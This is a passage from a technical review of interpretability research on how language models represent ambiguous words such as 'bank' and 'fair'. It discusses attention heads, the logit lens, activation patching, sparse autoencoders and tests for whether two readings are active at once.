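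That head might simply attend to the previous word, so Rivière and Trott also tried phrases like "friendly sort of lamb". With these phrases, it attended mainly to "of", while the other head still attended to "friendly". Neither head worked well when the clue was a verb, as in "He polished the case". In the larger model, several heads passed both tests.

To test whether the heads mattered, Rivière and Trott set the matrices that produce the heads' queries and keys to zero, which stopped the heads from picking out the relevant word. In the small model, this removed about 21 percentage points more of the original performance than doing the same to other heads in that layer. In the larger model, ablating six of the best candidates had a very small effect on average and no detectable extra effect in the layer that performed best. They suggest that the larger model's heads have overlapping functions,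 and they leave open whether these heads specialise in ambiguous words, since the heads might do the same for an unambiguous word, such as "pork" in "marinated pork".

Attention weights alone are not enough to show that a head selects a reading. Trott and Rivière (2026), in *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation*, compared 24 BERT-style models in English and Spanish and found that more attention to the disambiguating word went with worse performance, after accounting for model size, depth and other factors. A head that attends strongly from "fair" to "identical" is therefore worth ablating to test whether it selects a reading.

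### Do later layers separate senses better?

Most of this research compares vectors by the angle between them. For vectors *a* and *b*:

cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (length of *a* × length of *b*)

cosine distance = 1 − cosine similarity

Two vectors have a distance of 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles, and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Their lengths don't affect the distance.

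*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) used this measure on ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. A word's *self-similarity* at a layer is the average cosine similarity between its vectors in different sentences. If "dog" had the same vector in every sentence, its self-similarity would be 1.

Raw similarity scores are misleading because a model's vectors tend to bunch together in a narrow cone, a property called *anisotropy*. In the last layer of GPT-2, even two random words had an average similarity close to 1. A similarity of 0.95 between two uses of "dog" would be high if random words scored 0, but low if they scored 0.99. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average for random words at each layer. The corrected self-similarity fell with depth in all three models, which is why later layers are commonly described as more context-specific.

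But a word's vector can change with context even when its sense stays the same. Some of the most variable vectors in Ethayarajh's study were for "the", "of" and "to", which don't have many distinct senses. The vectors for two uses of "bank" could likewise become less similar because one is in a question and the other in a complaint, even if both refer to the place that holds money.

Later studies found that depth has a less regular effect. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that how well the exact word can be recovered from its vector goes up and down across layers instead of falling steadily. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) found in nine models that sharing a spelling makes neurons overlap more than sharing a meaning does. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (Marques, Heitmann and colleagues,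 2026) describes earlier work on Llama-2 in which information about word meaning peaked around layers 6 to 8 out of 32.

### Reading a prediction from the middle of the model

Angles are one way to compare two uses of a word. Another is to compare what the model predicts next, which normally requires waiting for the last layer. The *logit lens*, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020), gets a provisional prediction from any layer. It takes the vector at that layer and treats it as though it were the final one:

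provisional probabilities at layer *l* = softmax(output matrix × vector at layer *l*)

The output matrix holds the output vectors for all tokens, and the softmax is the usual way to convert scores to probabilities. The method can work because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, which tends to keep the numbers in the same format across layers. In GPT-2, predictions from early layers were often nonsense or only the right kind of word, but they usually approached the final prediction well before the last layer.

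The lens misses information that isn't yet in the form of a prediction. In one of nostalgebraist's examples, the text says that "when people say plasma" they sometimes mean a state of matter, then starts a second sentence about what they mean at other times. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word reached the top of the lens's list only in the last few layers. The model must have kept some record of the word until then.

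The lens also gave no plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, according to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), which proposes learning a separate translation for each layer. The Jacobian lens is a newer tool for turning activations into words.

To compare two predictions, researchers often use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If *P* and *Q* are the probabilities after two uses of a word, then:

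KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = sum over tokens *i* of *P*(*i*) × log[*P*(*i*) ÷ *Q*(*i*)]

KL divergence is 0 when the predictions are identical and has no upper limit. The order of the predictions matters, so it isn't a true distance. Suppose there are only two tokens, *P* gives each 50%, and *Q* gives them 90% and 10%. Then KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) is about 0.51, but KL(*Q* ‖ *P*) is about 0.37.

### Vectors that converge while predictions diverge

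In August 2026, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra combined these measures in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*. They studied GPT-2 Small (12 layers), Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) and Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers). Each model processed 156 to 167 pairs of sentences containing homonyms and 86 to 94 pairs containing polysemes such as "mouse". At every layer, they computed the cosine distance between the ambiguous word's two vectors and used the logit lens to compute the KL divergence between the two provisional predictions.

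For homonyms, the results were:

| Model | Measure | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | cosine distance | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 Small | KL divergence | 2.1 | 10.7 | 16.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | cosine distance | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | KL divergence (rank) | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | cosine distance | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | KL divergence (rank) | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.89 |

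The GPT-2 figures are means and the others are medians. For the two larger models, Scott and colleagues replaced the KL values with ranks between 0 and 1 because some values in the last layers were infinite. In all three models, the vectors were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved partway back together, while the predictions kept diverging. Polysemes followed almost the same pattern, which fits the suggestion that "mouse" may behave much like "bank".

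Scott and colleagues also measured the cosine distance between the two lists of pre-softmax token scores. In Llama and Qwen, this distance also fell in the late layers, but in GPT-2 it kept rising.

Two vectors can become more alike while the predictions based on them become less alike. Suppose, in a toy model, that each vector has two entries and the model can predict only "loan" or "mud". The score for "loan" is the first entry plus three times the second, and the score for "mud" is the first entry minus three times the second. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) are nearly parallel, with a cosine distance of 0.02, but the model gives "loan" a probability of 99.8% for the first vector and 0.2% for the second. The large shared entry keeps the angle between the vectors small but has no effect on the prediction, because it raises both scores equally.

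### What patching adds

Scott and colleagues then used activation patching to test whether the differences between the vectors affect the output. This requires pairs of sentences with the ambiguous word at the same position, such as "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money". They copied the vector at "bank" from one run into the other at a single layer, let the model finish, and counted how many of its ten most likely next tokens were also among the top ten in the run the vector came from.

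In GPT-2, the overlap for homonyms was about 34% after a swap in the early layers, 78% in the middle layers and 97% in the late ones. In Llama and Qwen, it was between 23% and 34% in the early layers and about 95% in the late ones. An early swap does little because "steep" or "local" is still in the sentence, and later attention heads can bring that information back to "bank".

Scott and colleagues correctly conclude that late-layer vectors determine the output even though they look similar, but this result is less informative than it seems. A model computes its prediction for the word after "bank" from only the final vector at "bank", so a swap after the last layer has to transfer the whole prediction. The middle-layer result is more informative, because the swapped vector decides most of the top ten tokens even though several layers of attention follow. But the swap still replaces the entire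 vector, including anything about grammar or style that differs between the sentences, so it doesn't isolate the word's sense.

Scott and colleagues also ablated one layer at a time by setting its residual stream to zero. In GPT-2 and Qwen, ablating a layer in roughly the first half of the model removed nearly all of the difference between the two uses in later layers. In Llama, the vectors lost less than 15% of their separation, but the difference between the predictions almost disappeared. They couldn't find a feature of Llama's design that explains this. A component that seems essential in one model may therefore not be essential in another.

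A high cosine similarity in the late layers doesn't show that a distinction has disappeared. If the vectors for "fair" under two definitions have a similarity of 0.98 at the last layer, the model may still be using the difference between them. A researcher should measure every layer, as Marques and colleagues also recommend, and compare the predictions before concluding that two readings have merged.

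### How much of the difference is about sense?

The evidence that senses separate most in the middle layers is weaker than the table suggests, because Scott and colleagues did not test sentences that use a word in the same sense but surround it with different words. Two "bank" sentences usually differ in many other words, which would push the two "bank" vectors apart even if the sense were the same. Their control compared "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" with "cat" in "The mouse chased the cat". In Llama's middle layers, the distance was 0.22 for these reordered sentences and 0.55 for homonyms. Word order therefore can't explain the result, but the reordered sentences contain the same words, so we can learn little from them about the effect of changing the surrounding words.

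Some of the sentences are also unsuitable. For all three models, the published list pairs "I need a pen for writing" with "I need a pen for pigs". The two sentences are identical up to "pen", so the vectors at that word must be identical too. The pair for "bank" has a similar problem because one sentence starts "The bank of the river", which puts the clue after the ambiguous word. The prompts for "fair" avoid this by putting the definition first.

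Another complication is that Scott and colleagues did not correct for anisotropy, the tendency of a model's vectors to bunch together. They argue that a correction would only strengthen the middle peak, citing evidence that vectors in GPT-style models bunch together most in the middle layers. But Ethayarajh found the most bunching in the late layers of GPT-2. The average similarity of random words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose almost to 1. In that model, the late drop in distance could be part of this general bunching.

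Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, had already dealt with both problems. They used ten sentences for each of a homonym's two senses and compared vectors by angle in degrees:

angular similarity = 90 − angle between the two vectors

After subtracting a baseline for random words, they calculated a disambiguation score, or *D-score*:

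D-score = average similarity of same-sense pairs − average similarity of different-sense pairs

A model whose vectors vary with context but not with sense would score about 0. Ma and colleagues tested 21 models and found no depth that was best for all of them. Four of the models show how much the best layer varied:

| Model | Best layer in English | D-score | Best layer in Chinese | D-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
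| DeBERTa-v3-large | 12 of 24 | 25.3 | 15 of 24 | 6.8 |
| GPT-2 (smallest) | 9 of 12 | 9.6 | 6 of 12 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 of 28 | 16.9 | 23 of 28 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 of 28 | 14.0 | 10 of 28 | 6.9 |

The English results for Llama and Qwen support part of Scott and colleagues' account, since separation peaked fairly early and then declined. The GPT-2 results fit less well, because separation peaked three-quarters of the way through the smallest version and at the last layer of the two largest. The best layer for Llama-3.2-3B was in the first quarter of the model in English but in the last quarter in Chinese, so a layer chosen in one language may be a bad choice in another.

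Larger models did not consistently do better. DeBERTa-v3-large, a BERT-style model, got the highest English score although Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B are about 16 times its size. Ma and colleagues credit its bidirectional design, which lets it use clues after the homonym as well as before it.

Scores were lower in Chinese. Simplified writing has merged some words that used to look different, so 台风 can mean either "typhoon" or an actor's "stage manners". Ma and colleagues suggest that this ambiguity may have contributed to the lower scores, along with the mostly English training data of many of the models.

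Most models also separated senses more easily when one was a noun and the other a verb, as with "fly", than when both were the same part of speech. Some of the separation for "fly" may therefore be grammatical. Both readings of "fair" are adjectives, so grammar would not help separate them, and scores for ordinary homonyms probably overstate how far apart those readings will be.

The best layer also depends on the task. *Evaluating Contextualized Representations of (Spanish) Ambiguous Words* (Rivière, Beatty-Martínez and Trott, 2024) studied BETO, a Spanish BERT-style model with 12 layers. One test word was *aceite* ("oil"), which has the same sense in "olive oil" and "cooking oil" but a different one in "motor oil". Layer 6 was best for distinguishing same-sense from different-sense pairs. Layer 12 was best for predicting how related people thought the two uses were, though it was hardly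 better than layer 7.

### From "bank" to "fair"

"Fair" was one of Scott and colleagues' homonyms. Their sentences were about a decision that seems unfair, a visit to a county fair and a woman with fair skin. The first uses the word in its moral sense, but leaves open whether fairness means identical treatment or attention to relevant differences. Showing that a model separates the moral sense from the other two does not show whether it separates these two conceptions of fairness.

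A researcher could adapt the D-score to the forced prompts by recording the vector at "fair" in the final question for many different cases, half with the identical-treatment definition and half with the tailored-treatment one. The score would be the average similarity between cases with the same definition minus the average similarity between cases with different definitions. The researcher should also compute it at the question mark and at the start of the answer. A high score could still mean only that attention had copied the word "identical" or "tailored" to the later tokens. The precedent prompts contain neither word, so they help check for this.

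Even a convincing result would support only the first of the four claims, that the model can represent each reading. The studies of "bank", "lamb" and *aceite* compare the same word in contexts that each make one sense clear. They show that a model can separate two senses in such contexts, but not that both senses are present when a single context leaves the choice open, as in "They met at the bank" or the open prompt about fairness.

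## Finding readings with sparse autoencoders

The vector at "fair" mixes information about spelling, grammar, topic and other things, so the distance between two vectors doesn't show which of these has changed. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks the vector into features that a researcher can inspect one at a time. Researchers have used such features to study garden-path sentences and moral foundations, which are broad themes such as care and loyalty. For "fair", a researcher would hope to find one feature for identical treatment and another for attention to relevant differences, then check which are active on the open prompt.

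### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

A *neuron* is one of the numbers that a feed-forward network computes between its input and output, and it "fires" when that number is high. Inspecting the model's neurons would be simpler than using a sparse autoencoder, but many neurons fire for unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, requests from web browsers and Korean text.

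This is *polysemanticity*, in which a neuron has several unrelated triggers. It is easy to confuse with polysemy, which is a property of words such as "mouse". A common explanation for polysemanticity is *superposition*, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) defines as a layer with *n* dimensions representing many more than *n* features.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) illustrates this with a tiny network that has to store five features in two numbers. When the features occurred often, the network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When features are rare, they seldom occur together, so storing extra ones causes less interference. Each feature then gets its own direction, most directions involve many neurons, and each neuron contributes to many features.

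A neuron can also be polysemantic without any superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by its own token. The loss is the average of −log(probability of the correct token), so lower is better. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict A's token with certainty but has to split its probability evenly among three tokens in the other situations, so the loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for both A and B.

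Because of the word-form confound, a neuron that simply responds to the word "bank" can look polysemantic. Word senses can also be in superposition. *Decom-Renorm-Merge* (2025) describes earlier work by Arora and colleagues, who found that a polysemous word's fixed vector is roughly a sum of vectors for its senses. If so, both senses of "bank" are present in every sentence before the model processes the context, and finding them at that stage does not show that the context left the meaning open.

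### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation **x** into a longer list of feature activations **f**, and a decoder, which uses **f** to rebuild **x**. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, write the two steps as:

**f** = ReLU(W_enc(**x** − **b**_dec) + **b**_enc)

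**x̂** = W_dec **f** + **b**_dec

Training sets the two matrices W and the two lists **b**. ReLU replaces every negative number with 0, so each feature's activation is either 0 or positive. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and the reconstruction **x̂** is a fixed starting point plus each active feature's direction multiplied by its activation. For GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 numbers, Minegishi and colleagues usually used 24,576 features.

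Training minimises:

loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ × (sum of the feature activations)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers also have to limit the length of the directions. Otherwise, the SAE could halve every activation and double every direction, which would reduce the penalty without making the activations any sparser. The SAE never receives concepts or labels, so a person or another model names each feature afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it most.

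The penalty can also hide that two readings are present. Suppose the readings have directions at right angles, and an activation contains both with strength 3. Using two separate features would give a penalty of 3 + 3 = 6. A single feature pointing diagonally between them could rebuild the same activation with a strength of about 4.2, which gives a lower penalty. If the two readings of "fair" often occur together, training may therefore produce one combined feature. An SAE that shows only one fairness feature on the open prompt does not prove that the model represents only one reading.

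### Do features distinguish word senses?

Researchers usually judge an SAE by its reconstruction error and by how many features are active at once. As *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) points out, neither measure directly tests whether the features match meaningful concepts.

Minegishi and colleagues designed a test with 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a polysemous word. In half the pairs, the word has the same meaning in both sentences, as in "an open space in the jungle" and "the space between his teeth". In the other half, the meanings differ, as when one of the sentences is about astronauts walking in outer space. For each sentence, they found the SAE feature that was most active at the shared word. A good SAE should have the same top feature when the meanings match and different ones when they don't.

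They tested three SAEs that other researchers had published:

| Model | Same top feature, same meaning | Same top feature, different meanings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 94% | 62% |
| Pythia-70M | 72% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74% | 70% |

For Pythia and Gemma, the top feature contained almost no information about whether the meanings matched. For GPT-2, it contained some, but most pairs with different meanings still shared a top feature. Minegishi and colleagues also trained their own SAEs on GPT-2 Small. Increasing the number of features from 8 to 64 times the length of the activation raised accuracy from 60% to 67%, where guessing gives 50%. Doubling the number of features again did not improve accuracy.

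They then compared ReLU with two newer functions, TopK and JumpReLU, which other researchers had introduced to get a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. TopK keeps only a fixed number of the most active features, and JumpReLU sets activations below a threshold to zero. The main score was F1:

precision = pairs with the same meaning and the same top feature ÷ all pairs with the same top feature

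recall = pairs with the same meaning and the same top feature ÷ all pairs with the same meaning

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) using ReLU scored 0.76, while those using newer activation functions scored between 0.62 and 0.67. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that better reconstruction and sparsity don't necessarily make an SAE better at separating word senses.

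The conclusion is sound, but F1 is a poor way to support it. An SAE that gave both members of every pair the same top feature would score 0.67, since half the pairs have the same meaning. One JumpReLU version came very close to this, with a recall of 0.995 and a precision of 0.50. It was also less sparse than the ReLU version, so its result doesn't show that better sparsity fails to help.

The TopK results are better evidence. The published precision and recall let us calculate how often different-meaning pairs shared a top feature. When the SAE kept 384 features, 62% of same-meaning pairs and about 27% of different-meaning pairs shared one. When it kept only 96, the figures were 88% and about 80%, so making the SAE sparser nearly removed the distinction. In deeper layers of GPT-2, reconstruction error and the number of active features both got worse, but the share of different-meaning pairs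 with different top features rose from around layer 6 onward. Choosing a layer by its reconstruction error might therefore select one where senses are harder to tell apart.

Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the most active feature may not represent meaning. They applied the logit lens to top features to see which tokens each one promotes. For "space", these included "flight" and "gravity" when the word meant outer space, and "vacated" and "occupancy" when it meant a gap between teeth. But for "ball" in the sense of a dance, the list began with "oons" and "istics", which complete "balloons" and "ballistics", so that feature seems to reflect spelling. Their ReLU autoencoder had 531 active features on average, so a test for "fair" should compare all of them instead of only the strongest.

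### Spelling or meaning?

Ait Hou and Hwa set out to measure how much of the overlap that researchers attribute to superposition really comes from shared spelling. They took sentences containing 407 nouns and verbs, each with at least two clearly different senses, and made four kinds of pairs:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" (money) and "bank" (money) | "bank" (money) and "bank" (river) |
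| Different word | "bank" (money) and "lender" | "bank" (money) and "foot" |

The important comparison is between the top right and the bottom left. If neurons mainly track meaning, "bank" and "lender" should overlap more than the two senses of "bank". If neurons mainly track spelling, the result should be the other way round. Ait Hou and Hwa summarise the comparison in a ratio:

lexical contribution = (overlap for same word, different meaning − overlap for different word, same meaning) ÷ (overlap for same word, same meaning − overlap for different word, different meaning)

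A positive ratio means that spelling contributes more than meaning. The ratio fell from 0.74 in GPT-2's first layer to 0.29 in its last. The average ratio was positive in all nine models, from BERT (110 million parameters) to Llama 2 (70 billion). The word-form confound therefore weakens with depth, but neither depth nor size removes it.

They also sorted individual neurons by how differently each one responded to a word's two senses:

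*d* = |average activation for sense A − average activation for sense B| ÷ typical spread within a sense

They called neurons with *d* above 2 sense-selective, and active neurons with *d* below 0.5 sense-blind. Fewer than 1% of GPT-2's neurons were sense-selective at any layer. Probes trained on these neurons identified the sense with 91.1% accuracy, compared with 41.9% for sense-blind neurons and 68.9% for randomly chosen ones. Probes on all three groups identified the word itself about 85% of the time.

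Some of the gap between 91.1% and 41.9% follows from the method, because Ait Hou and Hwa used sense labels to choose the neurons. To address this, they separately selected neurons that responded consistently to one word and not to others, without using sense labels. Of these, 67.3% were sense-blind and only 0.1% were sense-selective, which is more convincing evidence.

The evidence from ablation is mixed. Ait Hou and Hwa measured perplexity, which goes up when a model predicts text less well. Ablating neurons selective for the second sense raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences with that sense and by only 0.10 on the others. Ablating neurons selective for the first sense raised it by 0.55 on matching sentences, a smaller change than the 0.64 decrease from ablating random neurons.

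The confound also affects SAEs. In published SAEs for GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, between 18% and 36% of the features active for a word were sense-blind, depending on the layer. Quadrupling the number of features made little difference. At layer 8 of GPT-2, the share was 18% with 32,000 features and 22% with 128,000.

Ait Hou and Hwa interpret these features as responding to word forms, but a feature can be sense-blind for other reasons. One that marks nouns, for instance, would respond equally to both senses of "bank". Their most striking example is feature 5132 in GPT-2, which was sense-blind for 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "kick". Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, labels it "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", yet it fired on 47.5% of all inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa say that it encodes lexical form, but "foot", "church" and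 "kick" have no spelling in common, so it can't be tracking any particular word. It is better evidence that automatic labels can be badly wrong, so the label "fairness" isn't enough reason to trust a feature.

They also concede that neurons that fire for every sense probably represent the word before the model has disambiguated it, and claim only that such neurons aren't evidence of superposition. This matters for value terms because a feature that is equally active under both definitions of "fair" could represent either the word's spelling or the general concept of fairness that Dworkin's parent invoked. Discarding every feature that doesn't distinguish between senses would remove both kinds.

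### A check for "fair"

A feature labelled "fairness" should pass two tests before anyone treats it as a reading. It must respond to paraphrases that don't contain the word "fair", and it must respond differently to the two forced readings. The combination of results suggests what the feature represents:

| Responds without "fair" | Differs between readings | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
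| no | no | the spelling of "fair" |
| yes | no | fairness in general, or a related topic |
| no | yes | wording that goes with one reading |
| yes | yes | a candidate for a reading |

For the first test, the precedent prompts need new wording, since "unfair" contains "fair". For reading A, the paraphrase could be "The other pupils had good reason to complain that the teacher gave a dyslexic pupil extra time." For reading B, it could be "A dyslexic pupil had good reason to complain that the teacher denied them extra time." The researcher should also put "fair" into unrelated text, such as a weather forecast or an advertisement for a county fair, where the feature should stay off. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) has a useful first screen. A judge looks at ten texts that strongly activate a feature, and the feature passes only if one concept best explains at least six of them and no rule about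 wording is enough to explain them.

For the second test, the researcher can compute *d* between the two sets of forced prompts, using both the extra-visits and equal-visits cases so that a feature for "yes" doesn't pass. An SAE has so many features that some will differ between the sets by chance, so the researcher should use half of the prompts to pick candidates and the other half to test them. A candidate should also show the same difference on the paraphrased prompts as on the originals. Otherwise, it may be responding to the word "identical" or "tailored".

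SAEs are especially likely to pick up words like these. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains why with a simplified model in which every feature direction is at right angles to the rest. In that case, the best solution under the training penalty subtracts λ/2 from the strength along each direction and sets any strength below λ/2 to zero. Suppose the word "identical" has a strength of 1 along one direction, while the meaning of identical treatment, which people can express in many ways, has the same total length spread evenly over 100 directions, with a strength of 0.1 along each. If λ is 0.4, the solution subtracts 0.2 from each strength, so the feature for the word keeps 0.8 and the other 100 are set to zero.

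Their experiments show how common the problem can be. In 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they picked the 100 features that best distinguished step-by-step reasoning from ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each feature into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the features responded, counting weak responses. For 248 of the remaining features, they used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to search for text that activated the feature but contained no reasoning, and for paraphrases of real reasoning that left it inactive. None of the 248 passed this test. Some of them responded to openers such as "Let's break down".

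This search is strict because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples. A study that uses it on "fair" should also run it on a feature for an ordinary word sense, such as the river sense of "bank". If that feature also fails, the search may be too strict for any feature to pass.

A feature can also miss a paraphrase because of a flaw in the SAE. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) took texts that activated each feature, had a language model write ten similar ones, and measured how many of the new texts also activated it. Of 1,347 features with clear interpretations, 82 responded to half or fewer. People compared some of the texts that had failed with the originals and rated 79% as indistinguishable, almost the same as for texts that did activate the feature (83%). The average response rate was 92–94% in SAEs with about 65,000 features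 and 85–87% in those with a million, so a larger SAE is not always better for this purpose. These averages may be too high for a reading of "fair", because Tian and colleagues excluded rare features. The paraphrase test should therefore use many paraphrases, and one failure shouldn't rule a feature out.

*Feature absorption* can cause a misleading pass on the second test. Tian and colleagues describe a "math" feature that stays off when a more specific "algebra" feature is active, because using one feature instead of two reduces the penalty. Similarly, a general fairness feature might stay off under the identical-treatment definition because a narrower "equal treatment" feature has replaced it. The general feature would then differ between the readings, and might pass both tests, without representing the tailored-treatment reading. Researchers can detect this by checking which other features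 become active when the fairness feature turns off.

Researchers can also train an SAE on whole turns of conversation instead of single tokens. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) observes that many SAE features track syntax or the particular tokens a model uses to express a decision. Anthropic's researchers averaged the residual stream over each turn and trained an SAE on the averages. When a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, the strongest ordinary features were about numbers and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature was about incorrect answers to number puzzles. An AI judge preferred the turn-averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But they were worse for picking out the right turn from ten (74%, against 95% for ordinary features), partly because ordinary features often contain specific phrases from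 the text. Turn-averaged features might represent the reading behind a whole answer about fairness better than features at the word "fair". But they can't show whether two readings were active at the same token, because the average would look similar if the model had used one reading in the first sentence and the other in the second.

If no feature passes, the researcher should try a second SAE trained from a different random starting point, because the features an SAE learns can vary with the starting point. Barez, Wu and colleagues' (2026) survey of this research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, lists this instability among the known problems with SAEs. Even if neither SAE has a feature that passes, the model may still represent the two readings, either spread across many features or merged into one.

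## Testing whether two readings are active at once

Suppose a researcher has found one feature for identical treatment and another for attention to relevant differences, and both have passed the checks for wording and meaning. The next step is to test whether the open prompt activates them together. Averaging each feature's activation over many open prompts can't determine this.

### Why averages aren't enough

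Let every prompt have a score for reading A and a score for reading B, such as the activations of the two features. These invented numbers describe three possible models:

| Model | Scores (A, B) | Average A | Average B | A − B on each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-active | (0.6, 0.6) on every prompt | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Alternating | (1.2, 0) on half, (0, 1.2) on half | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 or −1.2 |
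| Empty | (0, 0) on every prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The co-active and alternating models have the same averages, although the alternating model never represents both readings on one prompt. Subtracting B from A on each prompt identifies the alternating model, but it can't distinguish the co-active model from the empty one. Many probes have the same weakness, because a probe trained to tell A from B places each prompt on a single scale from A to B. When a prompt falls in the middle, the model may be representing both readings or neither.

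A test for co-active readings therefore has three requirements:

1. Each reading needs its own detector, so that both scores can be high, or both low.
2. The researcher needs a baseline from prompts where neither reading applies. If both detectors also score 0.6 on a question about the weather, then (0.6, 0.6) on a question about fairness means nothing.
3. The researcher must count joint activity prompt by prompt, at the same layer and token.

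Counting requires a threshold above which a reading is treated as active. Here are two more invented models, with 100 prompts each:

| Model | Both active | Only A | Only B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Y | 20 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

In both models, A is active on 60 prompts and so is B. These totals put only a lower limit on the overlap:

share with both ≥ share with A + share with B − 1

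Here the lower limit on the overlap is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, which is the overlap in model Y. If the two shares add up to 1 or less, there may be no overlap.

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom counted how often pairs of SAE features were active on the same token in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They compared this with the rate expected if the two features were independent, which is the product of their individual rates. In the example, the expected rate is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The two readings coincide more often than that in model X and less often in model Y, as might happen if they compete. The post also used *Jaccard similarity*, the number of cases with both features divided by the number with at least one, which is 1 for model X and 0.2 for model Y.

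Two readings can be active at once even if this happens no more often than chance predicts. If both were active on every prompt, for example, the expected and observed rates would both be 1. The comparison with chance shows whether one reading is more likely to be active when the other is, and the comparison with the baseline shows whether their joint activity is related to the ambiguity.

A high joint count might also mean that the model is representing a single compromise between the two readings of "fair", such as identical treatment with a few exceptions. Clarke and colleagues found a similar case in Gemma, in a group of features that were active on the word "of" in phrases about quantity. One feature responded to "some of" and another to "all of". Both were active in "many of", where the "some of" feature was stronger, and in "almost all of", where the "all of" feature was stronger.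 Together, they represented a single intermediate quantity in each phrase. To help check for a compromise in the fairness case, a fourth version of the prompt could define "fair" as identical treatment with a few exceptions. If its scores match those of the open prompt, the evidence for two separate readings is weak.

Joint activity also became less common in larger SAEs, so the researcher should repeat the count with SAEs of different sizes.

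### Garden-path sentences and the number of parses

The most direct evidence about co-active readings comes from *garden-path sentences*, which suggest one grammatical structure and turn out to have another. In "The old man the boat", most readers take "the old man" to be a person, then discover that "man" is the verb. Each possible structure is a *parse*. Researchers often study the opening fragment, before any word has ruled out either parse. Three types matter here:

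| Type | Fragment | Garden-path parse | Alternative parse |
|---|---|---|---|
| "signed" (NP/Z) | After the politician signed the bill | the politician signed the bill | the politician signed, and "the bill" starts a new clause |
| "knew" (NP/S) | The guitarist knew the song | the guitarist was familiar with the song | the guitarist knew that the song was, say, too long |
| "brought" (MV/RR) | The woman brought the mail | the woman delivered the mail | someone brought the mail to the woman |

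Psycholinguists have argued for decades about how people parse such fragments. In *serial* parsing, as Lewis (2000) defines it, a reader pursues only the preferred structure, while in *parallel* parsing the reader pursues several. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) contrasts the serial Garden Path Model with constraint-based parsing, in which several structures are active and compete. Some parallel theories rank the parses, so a second parse can be present but much weaker than the first.

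A serial reader who chose different parses on different occasions would resemble the alternating model above, and average reading times might not reveal this, so researchers have looked for other evidence. *Multipath parsing in the brain* (Franzluebbers, Dunagan and colleagues, 2024) used brain scans of 49 English speakers and 35 Chinese speakers who listened to *The Little Prince*. The researchers ran the text through a parsing program that considered either one analysis at a time or up to five, and measured how unexpected each grammatical step was. In one example, two analyses of a fragment have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. Keeping only the likelier one gives −log₂(0.55), or 0.86 bits of surprise, while keeping both gives 0.

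The five-path scores fitted brain activity better than the one-path scores in both languages, in regions on both sides of the brain. Franzluebbers and colleagues conclude that human parsing follows several paths. But they chose which training stage of the parser to use by its fit to the brain data, and their evidence is a correlation between the parser's scores and brain activity, not a direct observation of two parses in a listener's brain. Researchers can at least record and change every activation in a language model.

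### Early evidence from completions

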